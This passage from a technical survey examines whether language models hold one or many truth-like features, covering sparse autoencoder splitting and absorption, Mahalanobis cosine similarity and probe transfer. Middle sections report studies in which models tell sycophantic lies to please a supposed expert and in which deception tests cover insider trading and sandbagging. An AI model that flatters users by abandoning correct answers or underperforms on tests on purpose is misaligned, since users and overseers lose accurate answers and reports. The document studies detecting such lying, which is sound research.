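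Combinations of the ten features add more candidates, because a probe that follows the truth on some topics and reverses it on the rest still passes the negation test. That makes 1,024 candidates, which Burns thought would probably still be manageable. But splitting by itself doesn't affect a method like CCS, which uses no dictionary, because the activations are the same whichever dictionary someone later trains on them.

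### Could there still be a definite structure?

The absence of a canonical dictionary doesn't imply the stronger view that the model itself has no definite number of truth-like features. The blue-square example even starts from a definite number, since the imaginary network has exactly six features and the nine latents redescribe them.

Shi and colleagues report a more extreme case from Makelov and colleagues, who considered artificial data with exactly two features, each producing a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on error and sparsity combined than the best dictionary of two, so counting the latents in the better-scoring dictionary would overstate the number of features by a factor of 500.

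Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a definite structure and that autoencoders recover more and more of it as they grow. They assume that the model's vector for any text $x$ is a sum of directions from a fixed list of $M$:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where at most $K$ of the values $z_i(x)$ are above zero for any one text. They prove that this list is unique in the following sense, provided that the directions are distinct enough and that every combination of $K$ features occurs at sufficiently varied strengths. No other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than $K$ active directions. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions in total needs at least $2K$ active ones for some texts.

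The condition that every combination occurs is strong, and the coloured shapes violate it, since nothing is both red all over and blue all over. Truth would violate it too if the model had a general feature for true statements and a specific one for true statements about geography, because the specific one would never be active without the general one. For nested features like these, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result under further conditions. A large enough dictionary, trained with suitable sparsity, has latents that fire on nearly the same inputs as the general feature and the specific ones, but their directions are no longer unique.

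The theory predicts that the most common features appear in small dictionaries and remain in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions.

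A more surprising prediction is that a general latent lost to splitting should come back once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues' example is a latent for words that start with "a". The table shows how often it fired on words with three particular beginnings.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

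In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of these cases, and the direction of each mixed its own prefix with the general "a". In the largest dictionary, the general latent worked again and the specific ones existed alongside it. Peng and colleagues call the mixtures molecules. They expect molecules to break up into atoms when an autoencoder has enough latents and can use enough of them at once, and they would explain many of the composed latents in earlier work the same way.

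If they are right, the model has a definite number of truth-like features. That number could be large, since the model could have a general truth feature and dozens of specific ones, all equally real. The theory therefore doesn't support Burns's claim that the number is small.

There are several reasons for caution. Embedding models are not the residual streams that truth probes read, and Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step. About 30% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries did not persist. The dip in the middle row of the table disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that the number of active latents matters at least as much as dictionary size. Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a language model. The theory is also hard to reconcile with Paulo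 and Belrose's finding that agreement between seeds falls as dictionaries grow, unless most of the added latents stand for rare features that the autoencoders recover poorly. The theory allows for this because it guarantees recovery only for features that are common enough.

### Choosing a grain

One response is to decide on the grain first, then look for a dictionary that fits. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose that latents should be "atomic interpretable units" that correspond one-to-one with concepts. They assume that each layer has an appropriate number of concepts. A dictionary with fewer latents than that must omit or merge concepts, and one with more will have latents that never fire or duplicate each other.

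Zhang and Wang use "atomic" in a relative sense, so their proposal doesn't imply that a model has one true set of features. A unit is atomic if the chosen explanation doesn't divide it further, and the test for whether a latent stands for one concept requires a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail. The right number of latents for truth is one if that set contains only "true statement", and higher if it lists true statements by topic. The proposal is useful for judging a dictionary once someone has chosen the grain, but it doesn't provide a way to choose it.

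Their experiments also show that latents can be hard to count within a single dictionary. In a dictionary for Pythia 160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the activations changed the model's output in nearly the same way. Two truth latents for different topics could be related in the same way. We would then count them as two if we cared about when they fire, but as close to one if we cared about their effect on the output.

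Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they think finding canonical units would take other methods. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that works best for the task. When they used the single best latent to classify texts, for example by language or by the sentiment of a review, the effect of dictionary size differed between datasets. When they tested removing one concept without disturbing others, larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not at every step.

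For truth, the choice would depend on how the latents will be used. A dictionary with one reliable general latent is better for flagging false statements on any subject than one in which that latent has split, even if the second reconstructs the activations more accurately. The second may be better for finding out why a model makes mistakes about geography in particular. In either case, a count of truth-like latents means little without the size of the dictionary, the number of latents active at once, and a check of whether another seed gives the same count.

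## The view that truth directions range from general to specific

Among researchers who train truth probes on one kind of question and test them on another, some find a truth direction that works almost everywhere, and others find a separate direction for nearly every task. A third view is that the same model has both kinds, along with directions that work for several kinds of statement but not all. If so, a single total would hide the most useful information, which is how widely each direction works, because it would count a direction that works everywhere the same as one that works only for arithmetic.

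### Evidence for task-specific directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes on three language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They used seven datasets of questions on general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Their probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct, which is slightly different from whether a statement in the prompt is true.

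The probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets but poorly to and from biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the directions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two of the general-knowledge datasets, had a similarity above 0.7. Pairs of probes with more similar directions also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59.

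"Orthogonal" is too strong for these numbers. Orthogonal directions have a cosine of zero, and a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. The activations of the main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. A cosine of 0.4 would therefore indicate considerable overlap.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and compared which weights remained. The overlap was above 30% for pairs of datasets that transferred well, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and below 15% for most others. This overlap is between coordinates of the 3,584-dimensional activation vector, not between latents of a dictionary. Because of superposition, a single coordinate may not represent anything in particular. Two sparse probes could also read the same feature from different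 coordinates, because the penalty discourages each probe from using several coordinates that carry the same information.

They then tried to rebuild each task's direction as a weighted sum of the other six, allowing any weights and choosing them using labeled examples from that task. The result performed worse than a probe trained freely on the task, so the task's best direction lies outside the space that the other six span.

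The best directions for seven tasks can share a part even if the seventh can't be rebuilt as a sum of the other six. Suppose the best direction for task $i$ is $t + s_i$, where $t$ is the same for every task and $s_i$ is specific to task $i$. A sum of the first six directions can contain $t$ but not $s_7$, so it can't equal the seventh direction.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with a strong shared part. A probe trained on all the examples from six datasets did much worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself, although six varied datasets should have helped it find $t$. But a probe trained on all seven did only slightly worse than the specialised ones, so one direction can apparently work fairly well for all of these tasks if the training data include them all.

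Other work has found similar failures. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 AUROC (0.5 is chance) on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored below chance, while probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Training on several datasets together raised the transfer score from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B but made almost no difference for GPT-2. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) examines individual neurons that predict when a model will make things up. Classifiers that used these neurons scored 0.78 within a subject area and 0.56 across areas.

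### Testing for both kinds in one model

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that poor transfer shows only that a probe missed the general direction, not that there isn't one. They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
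- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model abandoned its first answer for the expert's, they counted the new answer as a lie. Their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, did this 8.5% of the time. In the "expectation-inverted" dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and they counted *true* statements as lies because these went against the instruction. They also used three existing tests of deception, which covered insider trading, role-play and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

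Probes scored above 0.95 on the domain they were trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. These probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it tended to get them backwards. But a probe trained on all domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe.

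Ying and colleagues conclude that a domain-general direction exists. This is correct if "domain-general" means that the direction works in every domain, but it doesn't follow that the model has a general feature. Suppose each domain had its own truth feature, with direction $s_i$, that varied only within that domain. The sum $s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n$ would separate true from false in every domain, even though the features have nothing in common. Azizian and colleagues found that a single probe trained on all seven of their datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, which they took as evidence that the directions were distinct.

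A probe's transfer to a domain it wasn't trained on is better evidence for a shared feature. The five kinds of truth show this transfer, but sycophantic lying largely does not.

Because of the expectation-inverted data, the joint probe can do well on every domain only if it classifies "Paris is in France" as honest after an ordinary request and as a lie after a request for dishonesty. Its direction may give opposite values to a statement and its negation in both cases, which would make it truth-like, but it tracks something closer to whether the speaker follows their expected role than to whether the statement is true.

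### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

If the five kinds of truth share a direction, one would expect their probes to point in similar directions. By ordinary cosine similarity most of them don't, and many pairs that transfer almost perfectly have a cosine near zero. Ying and colleagues use a different measure for two probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

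Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain, which records how much they vary in each direction and how variations in different directions are related. If $\Sigma$ were the identity matrix, the measure would be the ordinary cosine. The measure is also the correlation between the two probes' raw scores on the test examples, because $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B$ is the covariance of those scores.

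A two-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between them. Take the probes $w_A = (1, 10)$ and $w_B = (1, -10)$. Their ordinary cosine is $(1 - 100)/101 = -0.98$, so they seem almost exactly opposite, but their Mahalanobis cosine is $(100 - 1)/101 = 0.98$. The probes give nearly the same scores because the activations barely vary along the second axis, where the probes disagree.

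Something like this happens in real models. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary in fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions. The Mahalanobis cosine between a probe and one trained on the test domain explained 98% of the variation in how well the first probe transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The low cosines that Azizian and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence of separate features, although this doesn't account for the failures of transfer.

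Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the relation is so close to a straight line. Let $s$ be the gap between a probe's average scores on true and false examples, divided by the spread of its scores within each group. If the two groups are equally large and the scores in each follow a bell curve,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}}$$

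where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second formula assumes that the comparison probe, trained on the test domain, separates the two groups very well. Both quantities rise with $s$ and level off in much the same way, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a line.

| $s$ | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
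| 4 | 0.998 | 0.89 |

The relation held with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in every condition they tried, across three models, several layers, and other subjects such as classifying texts by gender. It was weaker, at 0.79, when they replaced the comparison probe with the difference between the average activations of the two groups. The method needs labels from the test domain to train the comparison probe, so it can explain why a probe transferred but can't predict whether one will transfer to questions nobody can answer. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest using CCS to find the comparison direction without labels, but did not test this.

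Directions with little variance also cause trouble when researchers count every direction from which a probe can read something. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that a least-squares probe gives each principal direction $v$ of the activations the weight

$$w_v = \frac{\text{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\text{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance of that direction with the target, $\sigma_v^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, while one with covariance 1 and variance 10 gets 0.1. They trained probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B. The probe without a penalty fitted the birth years best, but changing the activations along its direction had almost no effect on the years the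 model gave. A probe with a strong penalty fitted less well, yet its direction did affect the model's output. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues used a very weak penalty for their main truth probes, so some of the directions they found could be ones that the model barely uses.

### Isolating directions by erasure

To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues remove directions in stages. Within each stage they proceed as in the experiment with twenty CCS probes, removing one probe's direction before training the next. Their procedure, Stratified INLP (for iterative nullspace projection), runs as follows:

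1. Train on all domains together and remove the resulting directions one by one. These are the general directions.
2. Do the same for groups of domains that still share information.
3. Train on each domain separately. The directions that remain are specific to it.

The first general direction classified between 85% (logical statements) and 100% (insider trading) of examples correctly. After the removals, most of the specific directions still did well on their own domain but scored near chance on the others.

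The procedure doesn't produce a count of features, because the researchers decide how many directions to remove at each stage. The paper's main text gives five directions for all domains, three for a group of four domains, six for a group of three, and four for each single domain, but its appendix describes a different sequence. Several general directions could also be separate noisy readings of one general feature, as with the twenty noisy numbers.

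To study directions of intermediate generality, they used another method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which changes the activations so that no linear probe can recover a given label. They erased one kind of truth at a time and retrained the probes. Accuracy on the erased kind fell to chance, while probes for the other domains still worked perfectly on their own data. However, some of these probes no longer transferred to domains where they had worked before, and the transfers that failed varied with the kind of truth erased.

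Ying and colleagues explain this with a model in which any group of domains can have a subspace that its members share and no other domain uses. Five domains allow 31 such subspaces, one for each non-empty group. They assume that erasing a domain removes every subspace it uses, and they look for the smallest set of subspaces that fits the measured transfers. The best fit gave the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains, rather than to one shared by all or to those used by only one.

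The assumption about erasure is too strong. Making the average activations of true and false statements equal is enough to hide the label from linear probes, and removing one suitable direction can do that. Suppose true and false statements differ along $(1, 1, 0)$ in the erased domain and along $(1, 0, 1)$ in another, where the first coordinate is a general truth feature and the other two are specific. Removing the first direction turns the second into $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$. Half of the general part remains, so a probe for the second domain could still rely on it. The experiment is good evidence that domains overlap to different degrees, but the sizes of the fitted subspaces shouldn't be taken literally.

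### Steering and post-training

A general direction may be readable from a model's activations without affecting how the model answers. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions, each paired with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They shifted the activations along one general direction and fourteen specific ones, and measured how this changed the difference between the log-probability of the correct answer and that of the wrong one.

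Most of the specific directions helped, with an average change of +0.05, while the general direction gave −0.07. These effects are small, since a change of 0.05 makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The useful directions mostly worked by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but it raised the wrong one more.

One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect the output. If so, counting the general direction separately would be double counting. They also point out that their general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and the sycophancy direction alone did even more harm. Marks and Tegmark's earlier experiments used only factual data, and in those, shifting activations along a truth direction changed how the model classified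 statements. The poor result may therefore be due to the particular mixture of domains.

The overlap also changes during training. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with chat versions that developers trained further to be helpful assistants. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8B model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The researchers suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but did not test whether it causes the behaviour. In two Qwen models, they saw the corresponding drop in similarity only when they trained the probes with a stronger penalty.

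### Layers, tasks and instructions

Most of these comparisons use a single layer and a single style of prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* varies both, using statements about cities and arithmetic in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Probes become accurate in early to middle layers for simple facts, but much later for arithmetic. A comparison at an early layer could therefore find a truth direction for facts and none for arithmetic.

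Probes can transfer very well between subjects at the right layer. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on average on simple statements about cities. Probes can also fail to transfer within a subject. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Probes trained and tested on lists of the same length were already less accurate with three cities, so the problem seems to be counting itself, though the longer statements could also play some part.

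Instructions in the prompt also affect truth directions. Adding "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it made the truth directions for simple facts almost orthogonal to those found without the instruction. This comparison uses an ordinary cosine, which may overstate the change, but transfer changed too. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to simple facts without the instruction and scored 0.96 with it. Neither a string of unrelated words nor "Read the following sentence" in place of the question had the same effect on transfer. Directions that look specific under one prompt may therefore be much more general under another.

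Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found more general directions in more capable models. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of that model. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. Some of the failures may be due to the choice of layer. In Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where the general direction is no stronger than the polarity-sensitive one, which reverses under negation. Probes on a later layer might have transferred better.

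Their other tests also favour a general direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes trained on plain statements transferred to statements with "and" and "or", and to MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. On MMLU they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. They also helped filter the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions. About 55% of the sampled answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe accepted and about 20% of those it rejected. The improvement is modest, but the probes did transfer from simple statements to the kind of task that Azizian and colleagues studied.

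### A third answer or a version of the others?

So far, erasure has not produced a definite list of directions. If it did, the spectrum would be a more detailed version of the first view, possibly with a higher count. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed directions that separated deceptive from honest arguments. They found about 20 such directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. As with the twenty CCS probes, these totals show only how many directions can be removed before probing fails.

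The list also depends on which domains are chosen. A direction shared by all five kinds of truth is fully general, but it becomes only partly general when sycophantic lying is added. Dividing empirical statements into geography and biology could turn a specific direction into a shared one, and would raise the number of possible subspaces from 31 to 63. The spectrum resembles the second view in this respect, except that the choice of domains sets the grain instead of the size of a dictionary.

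Once the domains, layer and prompts are fixed, whether a probe transfers from one domain to another depends only on the probe and the model's activations, whereas a feature count also depends on the dictionary. A table of these transfers is more informative than a total number of features. It could show that arithmetic and geography share a direction while sycophancy has a different one, however many features one assigns to them.

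A spectrum of directions also doesn't require a spectrum of features, because two features are enough to produce a continuous range from general to specific. Suppose a model has one general truth feature $t$ and one feature $s$ specific to arithmetic. Every direction $t + a s$ works to some extent on arithmetic, and the larger $a$ is, the more the direction depends on $s$ and the worse it is likely to do elsewhere when there is noise. The selective failures after erasure suggest that real models have more than two such features, but they don't show how many more. Someone who thinks there is a definite number of features can accept every result in the table of transfers and explain it with a list of general, partly shared and specific features, which the theory of Peng and colleagues also allows.

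Most of the specific directions are no more of a problem for Burns's plan, as rivals, than the topic latents that splitting produces. Sycophantic lying is a bigger problem. A probe trained on the five kinds of truth and a probe trained on all domains agree on most plain statements but not on answers that the model changed to please a user. One extra bit of information could decide between the probes if each followed a consistent feature, but the first scores close to chance on sycophantic answers, so it doesn't consistently follow either the model's original answer or the user's.

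## Whether splitting and absorption reflect the model or the training objective

Suppose an autoencoder has ten latents for true statements, one for each of ten topics. These latents could stand for ten specific features of the model, if truth directions range from general to specific. Or the model could have only one truth-like feature, and the ten latents could be a by-product of the sparsity penalty, in which case a different training objective would have given a single latent. To choose between these explanations, we need to know when an autoencoder splits a single feature of the model into several latents.

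### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose a model has two features whose directions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are orthogonal unit vectors. The parent feature $f_1$ is active on 25% of inputs. The child feature $f_2$ is active on 5% of inputs, and only when the parent is active. An active feature always has the value 1.

An autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct the resulting activation vectors perfectly in two ways. One is to learn a separate latent for each feature. The other is absorption, in which the child latent takes the combined direction $f_1 + f_2$ and the parent latent stays at zero whenever the child latent fires.

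| Activation vector | Share of inputs | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1 + f_2$ | 5% | parent and child | child |
| $f_1$ | 20% | parent | parent |
| 0 | 75% | none | none |

Absorption lowers the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25, but it also lowers the parent latent's recall (the share of inputs with the parent feature on which it fires) from 100% to 80%. The latent still never fires on inputs without the feature, so someone who looks only at the texts where it fires will see nothing unusual.

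The usual sparsity penalty adds up the latents' values instead of counting how many are active. With decoder directions fixed at length one, the child latent's direction is $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and the latent needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$ to rebuild $f_1 + f_2$. The expected penalty with absorption is then

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.271$$

This is a smaller saving than the count suggests, but 0.271 is still less than 0.30.

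Chanin and colleagues prove that the autoencoder can also reach absorption gradually. The parent latent reads the direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the child latent writes $f_2 + \delta f_1$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but with the frequencies above the penalty is $0.30 - 0.05\delta$, so it falls as absorption increases. Their proof lets decoder directions have any length, but the penalty also falls steadily when the length is fixed at one. The proof covers only one family of dictionaries, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

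They confirmed the effect by training autoencoders on artificial data with four features, using the same frequencies. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four exactly. When the child feature appeared only with the parent feature, the parent latent stopped firing on those inputs, and the two unrelated features were unaffected.

Absorption can also be partial. In one variant, the parent feature's strength varied, and the parent latent fired weakly alongside the child latent to correct the total. In another, the child feature appeared without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent's value was 0.67 when both features were active and 1.00 when the parent was active alone.

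The same thing happened in an autoencoder that had no penalty but capped active latents at an average of two per input. The data had about 2.14 active features per input, slightly more than the cap, so replacing two latents with one left room under the cap for another feature.

Suppose $f_1$ is "true statement" and $f_2$ is "true statement about capitals". The general latent would not fire on one true statement in five, including "Paris is the capital of France". If every true statement also belonged to one of five equally common topics, each with its own feature, absorption would reduce the number of active latents further. Without absorption, each true statement would activate a general latent and a topic latent, for an average of 0.50 latents per input. With five topic latents that each include the general direction, the average would be 0.25, and the general latent would never fire. The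 dictionary would then have no latent for truth in general, although the model has a feature for it.

### Absorption and splitting in first-letter latents

Chanin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B by asking the model for the first letter of a word. They used Google's public dictionaries for this model, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and trained a linear probe for each letter as a reference. No dictionary had single latents that did as well as the probes. Letter latents in sparser dictionaries tended to make few false alarms but miss many words, while those in denser dictionaries tended to miss fewer words but make more false alarms.

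The "starts with S" latent that misses "short" looks fairly reliable otherwise, with an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1. F1 combines recall with the share of the latent's firings that are correct. The latent that fires on "short" instead has a direction whose cosine similarity to the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction as the main latent would.

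They then set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's score for the letter S fell relative to its average score for other letters. For the "short" latent the drop was more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they first removed the S direction from the "short" latent, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the S direction on "short" even though the dictionary's main S latent was inactive, so in this case the gap is in the dictionary.

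Chanin and colleagues measured splitting with k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only the $k$ most useful latents. If one latent is enough to detect a letter, adding a second should barely help. Extra latents made almost no difference for N, but going from one latent to two raised the F1 score by about 0.08 for L, which had split into capital and lowercase latents. Chanin and colleagues counted any increase of more than 0.03 as a split, and found more splits in sparser dictionaries.

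Their absorption rate builds on this test:

1. Find the latents that together cover a letter, including any splits.
2. Find words on which none of these latents fires but the probe gives the right letter.
3. On each such word, estimate the effect of ablating every active latent.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent has by far the largest effect and its direction has some similarity to the probe's.
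5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The absorption rate was above zero in every dictionary tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some newly trained ones for small Llama and Qwen models. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates in the Gemma tests at about 0.35. The rate increased with dictionary size and sparsity.

The metric misses absorption when two latents share the absorbed direction or when the main latent still fires weakly. It also fails in layers after the 17th, because the model has already moved the letter information to a different token, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues therefore regard the measured rate as an underestimate. But they set three thresholds by hand, and Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has estimated how often the metric reports absorption where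 there is none.

### When nested latents can be stable

The toy example assumed features at right angles, but *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that a nested pair of latents is unstable at almost any angle. Dorrell considers an ideal autoencoder that always finds the best values for its latents, and asks which dictionaries could not be improved by any small change.

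For two latents $a$ and $b$, the condition works as follows. Let $z_b$ be the value of latent $b$ on some input and $m_b$ its average over all inputs. The quantity $z_b/m_b - 1$ is $-1$ when $b$ is silent and higher when it fires. Now look only at inputs on which $a$ is silent. The dictionary can be optimal only if

$$\min\left(\frac{z_b}{m_b} - 1\right) \;\le\; -\cos\theta_{ab} \;\le\; \max\left(\frac{z_b}{m_b} - 1\right)$$

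where the minimum and maximum are over those inputs and $\theta_{ab}$ is the angle between the two decoder directions. The same must hold with $a$ and $b$ exchanged.

If $a$ is a parent latent and $b$ its child, then $b$ is inactive whenever $a$ is. The minimum and maximum are both $-1$, so the cosine must be 1, which would make the two directions identical. Any other nested pair can be improved, and sparse training tends to remove it.

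After absorption, the same pair passes. In the example with frequencies of 25% and 5%, the parent latent is now inactive on the inputs where the child latent is active. The child's quantity therefore ranges from $-1$ to 19 when the parent latent is inactive, and the parent's ranges from $-1$ to 4 when the child latent is inactive. Both ranges include $-0.71$, the negative of the cosine between the two directions.

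Splitting also satisfies the condition, because a latent for true statements about geography and one for true statements about arithmetic rarely fire together. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the specific categories is "everything else".

He tested about 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 dictionary and found no violations on text like that used for training. He did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so the condition is strict enough that some pairs fail it. The violations tended to involve nested pairs.

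A dictionary trained with a sparsity penalty should therefore have almost no nested latents whether or not the model has nested features, so the absence of such latents is uninformative about the model. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. It also comes from an idealised autoencoder with the standard penalty, while the autoencoders that researchers train have simpler encoders.

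Dorrell's theory also implies that splitting continues as dictionaries grow. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a new latent pointing in the direction of that input's activation vector could replace both, at a lower penalty. With enough latents, it is optimal to have one for every input. Narrower dictionaries can do equally well if many vectors lie along the same line from a central point, since these can share a latent, and vectors close to the centre need none. But the objective doesn't make splitting stop at the model's own features.

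This seems to contradict Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who found that a general latent lost to splitting came back in a large enough dictionary. The objectives may explain the difference. Dorrell's objective penalizes all activity, so merging two latents into one always reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues' theory concerns how many directions an input needs at once, and an autoencoder allowed a fixed number of active latents gains nothing by using fewer. The dip in their general latent also disappeared when they allowed more active latents. Whether the general latent survives may therefore depend on how tight the limit on activity is.

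The objective can change the number of latents even without a hierarchy. Latents can't have negative values, so a feature that takes both positive and negative values needs two latents with opposite directions. Dorrell proves this for activations that vary along a single line, unless more than half of the inputs share the lowest or highest value. If a model represented truth as $+1$ for true statements, $-1$ for false ones and 0 for most other text, the theory would predict a "true" latent and a "false" latent for one feature in the model.

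### Changing the objective

If the sparsity penalty causes absorption, a different objective should reduce it on the same activations. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tested such an objective. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside each other. The largest one for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 latents, and the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 of these formed smaller dictionaries. Training minimises the sum of their reconstruction errors:

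$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction that uses only the first $m$ latents. (The full loss has another term that keeps latents from going permanently silent, and a cap on active latents replaces the sparsity penalty.)

Absorption now increases the reconstruction error if the parent latent is in a small dictionary and the child latent is only in a larger one. In the two-feature example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent latent. On inputs with both features, its squared error is 1 without absorption, because it does not reconstruct $f_2$. With absorption, the parent latent does not activate on these inputs, so the dictionary reconstructs neither feature and the error is 2. Averaged over all inputs, absorption adds 0.05 to the reconstruction loss, which outweighs the reduction in the sparsity penalty unless that penalty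 is very strong.

The table compares a Matryoshka autoencoder with an otherwise similar standard autoencoder, BatchTopK, which caps the average number of active latents. Both averaged 40 active latents.

| | Matryoshka | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance in activations explained | 70% | 72% |

These are large differences for a small loss in reconstruction, though training took about 50% longer. In a smaller experiment on a model trained on children's stories, a standard dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on the two names, which had their own latents. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and a general one that still fired on both.

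Shi and colleagues report that in a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries, absorption increased as dictionary size went from 4,000 to 65,000 latents for every design except Matryoshka. Matryoshka autoencoders also did best in two tests of how well latents isolate a concept, but a later audit recommends against using either test. In one of them, a dictionary made of the correct directions scored below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. The audit didn't examine the absorption metric.

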